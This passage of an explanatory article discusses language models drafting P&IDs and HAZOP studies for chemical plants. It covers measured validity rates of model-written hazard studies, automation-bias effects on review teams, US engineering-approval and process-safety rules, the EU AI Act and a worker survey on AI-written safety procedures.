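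The study also doesn't cover plants that had no accident. Many of these may run for decades with similar errors, and Kidam and Hurme note that only a small share of safety-related design errors ever cause an accident. They also acknowledge that choosing accidents with main equipment probably raised their percentage. The study does support the conclusion that serious design errors reach operation in plants that people designed and other people presumably checked.

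### When a model also drafts the hazard study

A HAZOP catches design errors partly because some of the people in the room did not produce the drawing. In the ammonia project, Claude Opus 5.5 drafted both the P&IDs and the HAZOP. The HAZOP section took four sessions and cost USD 11.83.

Parts of the draft are careful, such as the entry on furnace tubes overheated by a faulty temperature controller. The worksheet lists the high-temperature alarm but does not count it as a safeguard, because the alarm belongs to the same control loop that caused the overheating. It recommends an independent trip instead. Even so, Schweidtmann treats every entry as a proposal because no HAZOP team has met.

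A model that drafts both the P&ID and the HAZOP may omit the same hazard from both. For example, if it leaves the steam-side valve off the P&ID because it did not account for a burst tube, it may also leave that cause out of the HAZOP. The engineer then has two documents that agree, but their agreement is very weak evidence that either is complete. Using a separate session or a different developer's model for the HAZOP may help, but either would still take the incorrect 50 bar figure from the drawing.

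A model can also list a safeguard that the plant doesn't have. This error is easier to catch, because a program can check whether each tag in the safeguards column appears on the P&ID.

Most published tests assess the quality of model-drafted hazard studies on their own. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same P&ID to four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, and compared the results with a worksheet prepared by experts. All four models had similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. At those rates, a worksheet with 34 scenarios, the average for the most productive model, would contain about 6 to 13 valid ones.

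So a worksheet can use the right vocabulary in the right columns and still be mostly wrong. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. For E-101, that might mean telling operators to watch the steam pressure, which would help little if a burst tube raised the pressure within seconds. Newer models would probably produce more valid scenarios than these old ones. The gap between the two scores remains important, because a buyer could easily be shown only the higher one.

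Other studies used different methods, so their figures aren't comparable:

- Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested a structured workflow for hazard analysis on a small manufacturing case. It took less expert effort than a traditional workshop but was less complete than experts working alone.
- Liang (2026) describes a workflow that produces about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. Experts assessed the results qualitatively, because there are few industrial HAZOPs available for comparison.
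- Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, had system experts review a model's analysis of a portable water production unit for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They see the model as support for the early stages of a study.

The Fraunhofer result matters most here because the purpose of a HAZOP is completeness. Liang's figure shows how the team will spend its time. At three minutes per row, a team would need ten hours to review 200 rows, all of it on hazards the model listed.

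Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a theory of why this is harmful. Besides anchoring engineers to its own list of hazards, the draft takes up time they could spend searching for others and makes them doubt any hazard it doesn't mention. Managers, having seen a draft appear in minutes, also shorten the schedule. In Siddique's model these four effects multiply. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 70% of the hazards, and each of the four effects leaves 80% of what remained. (The figures are invented.)

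- Draft first: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 29%
- Engineer first, with only the schedule effect: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%

The model's own findings are added in both cases, so the hazards lost are ones the model missed. Nobody has measured these multipliers for HAZOP teams, and they might be much milder. Still, having the team complete its own worksheet before opening the model's takes little effort, and the same remedy works for drawings. Siddique warns that people may still drop a finding because the machine didn't list it, so the chair should ask for a reason before the team removes one.

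*Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes a workflow that adds evidence from outside the language model by simulating each equipment failure and attaching the result to the HAZOP row. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is, but the workflow simulates a burst tube only if somebody includes it among the failures. Equinor describes the output as preparation for a chaired team and "not an automatic approval mechanism".

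### What approval requires of the engineer

After the team's recommendations are closed, a responsible engineer approves the design. In the United States, state law determines who may approve work that requires a licensed engineer, and that engineer marks the documents with a personal seal. The engineer must usually have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which NCEES, the council of state licensing boards, defines in its model law as direct control and personal supervision. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) also forbids engineers to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control.

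Neither text makes an exception for work drafted by software. An engineer who only looks over a finished P&ID from a model has a weak claim to have controlled the work. The claim is much stronger if the engineer set the design basis, settled the doubtful assumptions, checked the relief cases and had the time and authority to reject the draft.

In Case 24-02 (2024), NSPE's ethics board considered an engineer who had used AI-assisted software to draft design documents and reviewed them only briefly. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board objected to the engineer's failure to check the work properly, not to the software itself. The opinion isn't law, but the case resembles the situation of a busy process engineer with a clean-looking draft.

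In many states, engineers who work on their own employer's plant are exempt from sealing rules, so a P&ID can go from draft to construction without a seal. Process-safety law matters more in those cases.

The US rule on highly hazardous chemicals applies to processes that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. It requires the employer to keep P&IDs and to document that the equipment follows recognised good engineering practice. A team must carry out the hazard analysis, and it must include at least one employee with experience of that process and one member who knows the analysis method. Before a new plant starts up, the employer must resolve the team's recommendations and confirm that the construction matches the design.

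The rule doesn't require a seal or specify who or what drafts the drawing, so a company may start from a P&ID generated by a model. But a HAZOP that exists only as a model-generated worksheet, like the one for the ammonia plant, would not meet the requirement for a team.

Having a model's worksheet can also create a duty to respond to it. Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) discusses tools that repeatedly flag a danger at a work site. The law firm warns that if the company does nothing and someone is hurt, the injured person may argue that the company knowingly tolerated the hazard. The same argument could apply to an unread row in a generated HAZOP. A team that uses such a worksheet should record its decision on each row, including the rows it rejects.

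According to SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?*, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in April 2026. The company had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records, and had not reviewed them for accuracy. The agency treated this as the manufacturer's failure. Drug rules don't govern chemical plants, but a plant owner would be unwise to expect a regulator to assign responsibility differently.

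The EU AI Act probably adds little for drawings. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, which includes being able to override them and staying aware of over-trust. These systems include AI safety components used in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and those in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment. A program that drafts a P&ID for an engineer is neither kind of component. An AI system that shuts down a running gas network could well be covered.

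The starting date has also been uncertain. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for safety components of regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. For a drafting tool, the Act's scope matters more than the date, and a company can't rely on Article 14 to give its engineers enough time to review.

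Schweidtmann argues that none of these texts covers the case where one agent drafts a design and another accepts it. Current codes assume that a person has taken responsibility for the design, but in this case no one has. He wants rules on who approves such a design, which records of the agent's work the approval must cite, and which automatic checks a certifying body will accept as evidence.

### A survey of AI-written safety documents

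A survey provides some evidence on whether workplaces review documents like these, though it concerns written procedures and not P&IDs. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a US company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) gives the study's publication date as 6 October.

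Tilo (2026) reports in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* that 51% of the 399 respondents who could see how their workplace produces safety documents said it uses generative AI to help write them. Only 49% of respondents said someone independently reviews the output before use, and 36% had personally seen an AI-generated document with a fault such as an outdated requirement, a vague instruction or a missing step. One in five reported an adverse outcome linked to such an error, most commonly a near miss (11%), and 3% reported serious injuries.

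These are workers' own accounts, and nobody confirmed that AI had written the faulty passage or that the fault caused the harm. Workers would also have seen faults in procedures that people wrote, but the reported results include no comparable figure. The sponsor sells safety products and benefits from concern about safety. The percentages justify looking into the problem, but they do not measure how often AI-written documents lead to injuries.

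Among company leaders, 74% reported independent review, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) gives the last figure in reverse, as the 77% of safety professionals who do not report a review. Some of them may not know whether reviews happen, but safety professionals are the most likely to be asked to do them, so their low figure is hard to explain if the reviews are taking place.

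The survey also included a small experiment. Respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. The researchers randomly varied whether a person had written the procedure, AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it with no review. When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 56% blamed company leaders or the safety department, compared with 49% for the human-written version and 39% for the reviewed draft. Only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the unreviewed document.

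A review therefore seems to reduce the blame on the company even when it misses the mistake. That gives managers a reason to put a reviewer's name on the document whether or not the reviewer had time to read it. Only 18% of respondents said their workplace has a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. For a P&ID, such a policy would need to name the approving engineer and state what that engineer must have checked personally, such as the relief cases for each side of E-101.
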